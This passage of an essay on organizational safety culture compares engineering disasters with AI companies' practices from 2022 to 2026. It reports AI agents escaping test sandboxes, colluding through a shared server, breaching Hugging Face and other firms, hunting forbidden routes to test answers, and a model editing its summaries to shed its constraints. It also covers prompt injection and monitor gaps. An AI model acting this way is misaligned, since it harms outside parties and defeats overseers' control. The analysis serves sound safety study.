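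After the 2022 season, Titan sat uncovered in a car park in Newfoundland, and in 2023 a ship towed it to the dive site instead of carrying it on deck. The NTSB found that the hull had suffered further damage of unknown origin after dive 82, and that OceanGate did not know how storage or towing might affect it. The investigators disagree about where the final failure began. The Coast Guard identified a glued joint at the front dome as the probable failure point, according to Divernet's *’Reckless disregard for safety’*, whereas the NTSB attributes the failure to local buckling of the damaged cylinder. Professional Mariner's *Titan report calls for stronger oversight of submersibles* reports that the Coast Guard also concluded OceanGate should have acted on the 2022 readings.

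### What Rush's presence aboard shows

Rush was piloting Titan when it imploded, which is strong evidence that he did not expect it to fail that day. If he had thought an implosion likely and cared only about money, he could have sent another pilot. His presence is much weaker evidence of how safe he thought the vessel was. He may have knowingly accepted a risk, as Frederick Baetjer did with X-rays, and his remark about diving again to see what happened suggests that he was at least partly unsure.

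Rush may have sincerely trusted the Titan's hull and still misled regulators, if he saw them only as an obstacle. A former technician testified that Rush had said he would "buy himself a congressman" if the Coast Guard became a problem. According to NewsNation's *Titan submersible disaster was ‘preventable,’ Coast Guard says*, investigators accused OceanGate of downplaying, ignoring and falsifying safety information to protect its reputation and avoid scrutiny. gCaptain reports that the company also exploited a vague legal category for research vessels to escape the inspections required of passenger vessels.

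Rush had also seen Titan return safely many times. The final hull completed 13 dives to the wreck in 2021 and 2022. That was too few to rule out a one-in-five chance of disaster on the next dive, and the risk probably rose as the hull suffered damage. Two of the 13 dives came after the bang, and they made Titan look safer even though its hull was already damaged.

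## What AI developers have believed and done, 2022 to 2026

Many leaders of AI companies say that their technology could be catastrophic, whereas Ernest Codman, Thomas Midgley and the managers of Fukushima Daiichi told people that theirs was safe. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2026 Anthropic warned of a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade, according to the Financial Express. Paul Christiano, a researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation that September, wrote that there was a serious risk of people soon losing control of AI irreversibly, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese news report by 华尔街见闻.

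Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called the concerns of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "distraction", according to *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* in Tom's Hardware.

Among companies that accept the danger, the relevant belief is that they can manage it, or at least manage it better than their rivals. In October 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", according to The Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

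Louis Slotin is a closer precedent for AI developers than Codman. He knew what a chain reaction could do to him and trusted his own hands to prevent one. People who fear a hazard usually take precautions, and if they make a mistake, it is to trust those precautions too much.

Comparing itself with rivals also gives a company a reason to build something it considers dangerous. The argument is that others will build it anyway, so the world is safer with careful developers in front. This may be true of one company, but if several press ahead because each thinks it is the most careful, all but one are wrong, and together they speed up the race they are worried about.

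### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and learned from what its users did with it. The company calls this approach iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear in use. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes several layers of protection against misuse and adds, "We assume change, and we build so we can adjust quickly and appropriately." OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced revised rules for dangerous capabilities, likewise credits "lessons from the field".

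Releasing weak systems early is a serious answer to an old problem. People can control a technology most easily before it spreads, but they learn its effects only afterward. A company that releases weak systems early can learn while its mistakes are still small. Like weather forecasters, the makers of a chatbot with millions of users get quick feedback, at least on common faults.

Iterative deployment works only if harm shows up soon, the first serious failure is small enough to survive, the developer can withdraw or repair the system, and each new system resembles the last closely enough for the lessons to apply. X-rays did not meet the first condition, because the injuries took years to appear.

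In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indefinitely delayed a model that people would be able to download and run themselves. He said it needed more safety tests because nobody could recall it once it was released, according to *OpenAI*, a Greek news report from Liberal.gr.

### Four mechanisms of drift

Barkett and colleagues argued in September 2026 that AI companies show the same organizational drift that Vaughan found at NASA. They name four mechanisms behind it and have much better evidence for some than for others.

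The first is production pressure. Companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China, so a safety test that might delay a release looks like an obstacle. Barkett and colleagues say that the burden of proof has shifted to those who want caution, as it did at NASA. The pressure is plausible, but three of the four works they cite for the shift date from 2018 or earlier, before ChatGPT, so they can't show how today's companies decide on a release.

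The second mechanism is false assurance from prior success. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, people take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are good. Each uneventful release makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model, even if that model can do far more. Barkett and colleagues point out that AI systems have often done well on standard tests while behaving in worrying ways that the tests were not designed to detect.

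They use "structural secrecy", the third mechanism, to mean that the division of labour keeps safety information from the people who could act on it. Their evidence is a series of public resignations. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), left in May 2024 and said that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). But his complaint was about priorities, and he was senior enough that the company's leaders must have known what he thought. His resignation is therefore better evidence of production pressure than of structural secrecy.

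Some of the resignations had little to do with safety tests. The researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew (2026), which Barkett and colleagues cite. People who leave in protest are also more likely to speak publicly than those who stay because they are satisfied.

The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. AI never had a strong regulator to lose, but it clearly lacks an outside check. AI companies write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed, much as Boeing's employees certified parts of the 737 MAX. Outsiders find it hard to check the results because people acquire the necessary expertise mainly by building the systems.

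Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the resignations, changing policies and gaps in testing are consistent with drift but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions. It is often unclear whether an AI system's odd behaviour is a warning or normal, whereas an engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring. Barkett and colleagues also admit that AI companies are far more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were. They argue that awareness is not enough while the organizations stay the same, but concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

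### Johann Rehberger and untrusted output

In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to a narrower problem, the growing habit of letting language models take actions without a human check. Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, his essay on the subject, describes how this habit forms. A model may misread an instruction, or an attacker may hide instructions in a web page or email that the model reads (prompt injection). Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and companies gradually drop the check because "it worked last time". They confuse the absence of a successful attack with good security, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes in a piece also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*.

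A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety for an AI agent facing attackers than it is for a rocket. If an agent has handled 1,000 emails safely, the rule of three suggests a failure rate of at most 0.3% per email, but only when future emails resemble the earlier ones. An attacker who finds a wording that fools the agent will send that wording again, perhaps to thousands of companies at once.

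Rehberger's essay is an argument and does not measure how often companies remove their checks. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused a loss that made headlines.

### The Hugging Face incident

A different precaution, isolating AI systems during tests, made headlines in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models, including an unreleased research model, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. During the tests, AI agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what OpenAI had assumed and what went wrong.

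OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents in these tests were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another, and OpenAI had tested the sandbox. But the sandboxes shared an internal server that supplied software and could reach the internet. Every agent's isolation therefore depended partly on that one server, much as the backup systems at Fukushima depended on staying dry.

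OpenAI had deliberately left out safeguards that it uses in its public products. This was a reasonable way to find out what the models could do, since a safeguard that stops an attack also hides the model's ability to carry it out. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run on these tests. Safety therefore depended almost entirely on the sandbox, much as it depended on the Therac-25's software after its makers removed the hardware interlocks.

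Agents got around the isolation, left messages for one another on the shared server and looked elsewhere for answers to the tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the server as a message board in the week of the attack. Agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. Signs of trouble had appeared two months earlier.

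| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn of the board or grasp its importance |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
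| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made the shared server fail | The security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the server, and testing resumed |
| 8 July | Agents were back on the internet and had rebuilt the board | OpenAI did not detect this at the time |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to the attack the next day |

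Axios reported the June alert in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned of its part when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

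The repair of 5 July is the most instructive step. The security team treated the failure as a server fault and fixed the server well enough for work to continue. A different team had seen agents break their isolation rules in May, which would have suggested that the agents would try again. This is much better evidence of structural secrecy than the resignations are, and it closely matches Barry Turner's account of scattered facts.

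The table leaves out the alerts that staff rightly dismissed in those weeks, so the signs look more damning in hindsight than they did at the time. But nobody needed to foresee the attack to see that something was wrong. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other, and by June staff had evidence that they could reach both. NASA had likewise grown used to debris that its own specifications ruled out. Axios quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the company's summary, published the same day, says "should have".

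Most of what is known about May and June comes from OpenAI. The company invited investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of AI, but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. The investigators could check how the agents behaved during the attack, but not why managers had missed the earlier signs.

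OpenAI traced the agents' persistence partly to the test itself. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed as intended kept trying other ways. The scoring in some training tasks had also rewarded success by forbidden means, a mistake similar to that of participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, who gave lucky managers credit for good outcomes.

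OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company had used its investigation of the incident to make the monitor better at recognizing this kind of behaviour. The monitor should therefore do well on this incident, and its performance on an unfamiliar one is harder to predict. Alan Chan of GovAI, a research institute, said that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

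OpenAI probably believed that its sandboxes were secure. It exposed its own systems to the agents, which read 956 of its stored secrets, and it had nothing to gain from the attack. But as with Castle Bravo, people who had no say in the test bore part of the risk.

### The same assumption at other companies

Anthropic announced in July that its Claude models had broken into three companies during tests. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. According to Gioino, Anthropic, too, had run the models without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. Axios reported that Meta also said one of its models had hacked real systems during testing.

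A single sandbox failure may come from one team's carelessness, but similar failures at several companies within months suggest that the companies all assumed a model under test could do no harm outside the test. That assumption was fairly safe while models were too weak to escape, and the companies seem to have kept it after models became stronger. Chan said that models inside the companies, which are the newest and least familiar, often have not been through much safety testing.

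METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Like the count of early X-ray victims, this figure cannot show how common the problem is.

### The pauses of August and September

In August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It had a second reason for caution, because tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's own rules.

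Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) lists the changes that followed. OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, restricted network access and extended its monitoring to more work in which models use tools. The monitoring increased the computation needed for the work it covered by an estimated 20%. If an alert suggested a serious breach, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

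The 30-minute rule shifted the burden of proof to staff who wanted to continue a test. In June, staff had let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have required them to stop it unless they could explain the alert. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research, a sacrifice that Barkett and colleagues would not expect from an organization that takes in warnings without acting on them. But the pause was limited: other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and the largest run restarted on 28 August, as OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

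In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. David Robinson, who had just left the company, wrote that monitoring had raised an alert in a recent incident, apparently this one, but had not shut the model down. 华尔街见闻 reported that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. If the alert fell under the August rule, the run continued for about five times as long as the rule allowed.

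This second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. During the pause, the company barred internet access and had teams of its own agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents escaped, found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI says that it fixed what they found. The company deliberately looked for its own errors before continuing, as the physicists at Los Alamos had done.

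OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This does not rule out a difficult route, or one that monitors would notice too late. METR and Redwood reported separately that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

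### David Robinson's criticism

Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In October 2026 he published *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, an essay in The Atlantic. He wrote that his colleagues were smart, worked hard and tried "to make good choices", in a passage quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. But he thought that people who had succeeded through extreme confidence lacked the humility the work required.

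He objected mainly to iterative deployment itself. He called it trial and error, said that it "guarantees periodic failures" and warned that the failures were growing with the systems' abilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Expected harm can grow even if a company learns quickly. In an invented example, a company halves the chance of a serious failure with each generation of models, but each generation can do five times as much damage. The expected harm is then multiplied by 2.5 with each generation, and after three generations it is almost 16 times its original level.

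Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, and noted that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or reactors from melting. The comparison supports him less than it seems to, because those industries also learned from failure. Airlines became safe largely by investigating crashes, and the nuclear industry had Chernobyl and Fukushima. Even their worst accidents left other people able to learn from them. Robinson's case is strongest for failures that might not allow this, such as an irreversible loss of control, and weaker for the many faults that a company can find and fix while a system is in use.

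OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had recently done both, but that does not answer Robinson's complaint that the company reacts after something has gone wrong. His evidence is limited because he worked at one company and knew its safety reports best, and people who stayed may see the same events differently.

### Safety evidence or competitors' moves?

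Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test of whether AI companies are learning or drifting. They expect a company that is learning to change its policies when new safety information appears, and one that is drifting to change them after competitive events, make its rules more permissive, and entrench exceptions for competition.

Two policy revisions fit the second pattern. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy to let itself adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* quotes a former employee, Steven Adler, who complained that OpenAI had quietly stopped requiring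 safety tests of some modified models. But the revision also set stricter requirements for showing that safeguards were sufficient.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy also added regular reports on risk. A safety rule that depends on a competitor's position is what Barkett and colleagues would expect from drift, and it removes the protection when the race is closest, though pausing alone may achieve little if rivals carry on.

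Later decisions were more cautious. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

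| Date | Decision | Stated reason or preceding event | Effect on caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones | Competition | Looser |
| July 2025 | OpenAI delays a downloadable model | Need for more safety tests | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Competition | Looser |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and extends monitoring | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Tighter |
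| August 2026 | Anthropic pauses riskier training | Break-ins during its own tests | Tighter |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training again | A model reaches the internet | Tighter |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests | Tighter |

Both predictions were therefore partly correct. The companies loosened standing policies with competitors in mind. They tightened their practice after safety evidence, mostly through pauses and delays that could end within weeks, although OpenAI's new monitoring rules may last longer. Seven decisions by two companies are too few to establish a pattern, particularly without a fixed rule for choosing them.

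OpenAI's reasons for acting are also hard to separate. After the Hugging Face attack, it faced a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general and requests from other states to preserve documents, so it would have had reason to act even if it had learned nothing. The shelved release is better evidence of learning, because the company gave up a product in response to a warning from its own tests. The best evidence against learning is that the signs in May and June, which were as real as the attack, led to no pause while only OpenAI's staff knew about them.

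OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If OpenAI is learning, we would expect the new version to make the monitoring and stopping rules permanent and narrow the exception for competitors. Drift would be the better explanation if the exception grows and the 30-minute rule disappears once attention fades.

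## Which safety practices AI teams can adopt, and how well they work

David Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants and airports. That would help only if the safety practices of those industries also work for AI. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they have different AI systems in mind.

### Do other industries' methods transfer?

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not so new that engineers must reinvent safety for it. Safety science attributes accidents to how people, machines and incentives interact, as well as to broken parts. On this view, an AI company can learn from Chernobyl without understanding reactors, because it faces the same hurry and the same reluctance to hear bad news.

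In 2021, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. The next year he urged researchers to write a specification of hundreds of pages that sets out how an AI system should behave in each application and how much error is acceptable.

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes (2026) quotes both remarks and disagrees. Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety, used to work alongside engineers who built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. Those engineers knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions. They could predict its performance from its parts, and they designed tests that produced many measurements to compare with the predictions,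 because a result that showed only that the device had passed might have hidden a gap in their understanding.

Byrnes thinks nobody can yet do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that roughly matches the most capable people. His example is an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had thought of one. Such an AI would be valuable because its owners could not say in advance what it should do.

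Byrnes argues that specifying only what an AI must not do, such as break the law, would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to build that in reliably either. An AI that follows a list of rules literally will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it follows the intent of the rules, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. He still considers the safety practices the bare minimum for getting something right the first time in new conditions. However, he thinks AI companies have neither the ability nor the culture to carry them out.

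The two sides differ more in subject than in opinion, since Kroll and colleagues set aside hypothetical future AI and Byrnes writes almost entirely about it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, help show which practices depend on the dispute. They divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps, from describing where a system will operate to arguing that the finished system is safe. Makers of general-purpose AI models struggle with the early steps because they don't know how customers will use the model, and with the later ones because they don't understand how a trained model works.

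Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check a system against its safety requirements. The mistakes came earlier, when engineers decided what the system had to be safe against, as with the 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor. An AI team can improve its list of dangers without fully understanding its model, and it needs even less understanding to set a rule about who may stop a test.

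Another objection is that disasters are a one-sided sample of history. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use leaded petrol and Chernobyl as warnings in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but people have also raised many false alarms. For example, some biologists feared that altered *E. coli* would cause an epidemic, but none occurred. The objection is strongest against measures with large downsides, such as a long ban on a technology. It is much weaker against an hour-long meeting, which is worth holding even if most alarms are false.

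### Normal accidents and high reliability

Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and published it in 1984. It holds that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next so quickly that nobody has time to intervene.

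A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely spreads. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that such systems will eventually have a serious accident, however careful the staff are. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds complexity.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Karlene Roberts and Todd La Porte, studied organizations that seemed to contradict this prediction. Air traffic controllers and the crews of aircraft carriers did dangerous, complicated work every day with few accidents. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* summarizes five habits that later writers drew from such cases. These organizations pay close attention to small failures, distrust simple explanations, watch what is actually happening in their operations, prepare to recover from surprises,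 and let the person who knows most about a problem decide what to do, whatever their rank.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons because their record, with no accidental nuclear explosion in decades, seemed to strongly support high reliability theory. If he found many narrow escapes even there, Perrow's theory would look stronger.

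Scott Sagan found many near-accidents in the history of American nuclear weapons. One night in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired it wrongly, so it signalled fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. The military had installed the alarm for safety, but it created the danger, much as Perrow would have expected.

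Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, although he had begun with some sympathy for high reliability theory. But the fighters stayed on the ground, and a supporter of that theory can credit the officer who stopped them. The two theories are hard to test against each other because neither predicts how many near misses an organization should have. Sagan's cases do show that an organization with a clean record had faced more danger than outsiders knew.

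Perrow's theory gives AI teams a reason to simplify and slow down their systems as well as add safeguards. The server that OpenAI's isolated agents shared in 2026 was the kind of hidden connection he described. The high-reliability research is harder to apply because controllers and carrier crews repeat similar tasks and soon learn of their mistakes, while AI researchers keep building things that nobody has run before. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* suggests that the people who design new aircraft for the carriers might be a better model than the crews.

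### Authority to stop

Under SUBSAFE, the managers responsible for a submarine's schedule cannot waive its technical requirements. AI companies seldom separate responsibility for schedules from authority over safety requirements so clearly. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The people who can overrule the safety group are therefore also responsible for the company's products and income.

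OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release, but only that the advisory group "may" review the results. Voluntary guidance issued by American federal agencies in October has a similar gap. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance advises companies to start or resume training only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. Senior leaders are then answerable for the decision, but they aren't independent of the schedule.

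The evidence for independent authority comes almost entirely from individual cases. At Thiokol, Robert Lund had the standing to hold back Challenger's launch but gave way when his superior told him to think like a manager. SUBSAFE introduced separate authority together with audits and strict rules of evidence, so no one can tell from its record how much the separation contributed. Someone independent of the project may also stop work too readily, having no stake in the schedule, or may know too little to stop it at the right moment. Kroll and colleagues argue that a critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence, and that the organization must agree beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive.

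### Stop conditions written in advance

Large internet companies already make such an agreement about reliability. They set an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate in a given period. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time, for example, can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once failures use up the budget, the team delays new features. Kroll and colleagues think this works because leaders commit themselves before they know which launch the rule will delay. Leaders can often override the rule, but the companies deliberately make this difficult and require a written review afterwards.

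A company can allow itself a set number of outages because they are frequent and usually survivable. Since it can't do the same with catastrophes, its conditions for stopping have to be based on earlier signs, such as an agent reaching the internet. The federal guidance recommends policies for shutting systems down when control fails or monitors stop working. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI adopted a similar condition, a 30-minute rule for unexplained alerts.

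Companies can also rewrite their conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies set out when they would halt development but allowed for changes as the developers learned more. Anthropic abandoned one such condition, its pledge to pause, and NASA waived another, the launch constraint, before six shuttle flights in a row.

Shared conditions might hold up better, because a company that stopped would not be stopping alone. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggested measuring a model's capability with perplexity, a score for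 how well the model predicts the next piece of text, and other tests.

The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs, and that outsiders cannot verify the company's figures. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. A shared stop condition is of little use unless outsiders can tell when a company has reached it.

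### Premortems

In a premortem, a method popularized by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. The exercise lets people voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal.

In a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as merely possible. This is the source of advocates' frequent claim that imagining a failure as real makes people 30% better at identifying its causes. But the researchers counted the reasons without checking whether they were correct, and longer lists may contain more bad guesses as well as more good ones.

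In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins compared the premortem with other ways of examining a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. That is useful for a team that is too sure of itself, but it does not necessarily make the plan better.

A team could instead appoint one person to argue against the plan, but Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which such a devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues knew the dissent was not sincere. A premortem may avoid this problem because everyone takes part and can raise doubts they really hold. It takes so little effort that a team could reasonably use it on this evidence, as long as someone has the authority to act on the doubts people raise.

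### Incident reporting without blame

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and in return the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. Investigators learn of near misses that would otherwise go unrecorded. It is difficult to measure how many accidents this prevents, because a rise in reports may mean that pilots are making more mistakes or that they are admitting more of them.

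In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, expected hospital units with better teamwork to make fewer medication errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. Nurses in those units seemed more willing to report mistakes. A manager who treats every rise in reports as bad news will therefore punish the most open teams.

Reports of success also need caution. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* describes a hospital programme in which serious safety events fell to zero over nine years, which its author found hard to believe. The hospital counted an event only if staff reported it and care had departed from the hospital's standard, and the second condition left room for judgement.

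A "no blame" policy can still set limits on conduct. In what safety researchers call a just culture, an organization says beforehand which conduct is unacceptable and does not punish failures that arise from acceptable conduct.

OpenAI set up a reporting system for misaligned AI behaviour in September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* says that any employee can flag a case and ask the company to publish it, but technical staff decide whether to publish. In one of the first six cases, an unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its own work so that it would disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of summary editing. It warned that the six reports do not indicate how often its models misbehave. The reports would be more useful if other companies published similar ones. The federal guidance calls for such reports, including reports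 of near misses, but they are voluntary.

### Checklists

Two large studies of the World Health Organization's surgical checklist reached very different results. The checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments.

| Study | Hospitals and operations | Deaths, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, 2009 | 8 hospitals in 8 countries, about 7,700 operations | 1.5% and 0.8% | 11.0% and 7.0% |
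| Urbach and colleagues, 2014 | 101 hospitals in Ontario, about 216,000 operations | 0.71% and 0.65% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use the checklist. The hospitals in the 2009 study had agreed to take part, received help introducing the checklist and knew that researchers were watching. In Ontario, the government required hospitals to report publicly whether they used it, and nearly all claimed to use it almost every time. The small fall in deaths there could have been due to chance. The Ontario data are also compatible with a fall of about a fifth, but hardly with the near-halving that the 2009 study found.

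One likely reason for the difference is that a nurse can tick a box without asking the question. Another is that Ontario's patients were already at lower risk, so their outcomes had less room to improve. A checklist seems most promising for simple steps that people forget under pressure. An AI team might use one to confirm before each test that the monitor is running and the network is closed. OpenAI's monitor was not running during the July tests, but a checklist would have helped only if the company had intended the monitor to be on.

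### Outside review

An outside reviewer has less reason to defend a design, but may have reason to please whoever hires them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues tested the effect of changing this arrangement in an experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For randomly chosen factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

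This is better evidence than most safety practices have, because the factories that got the new system were chosen at random. But measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI model, and the experiment changed several things at once. It still suggests that AI companies should not choose who reviews them or what the reviewers may look at. OpenAI restricted what reviewers could look at when it limited METR and Redwood to one week of the Hugging Face affair.

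Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It could spread good methods, but if the companies also fund it and choose its reviewers, it may have the same weakness as Gujarat's original auditors.

### Safety cases

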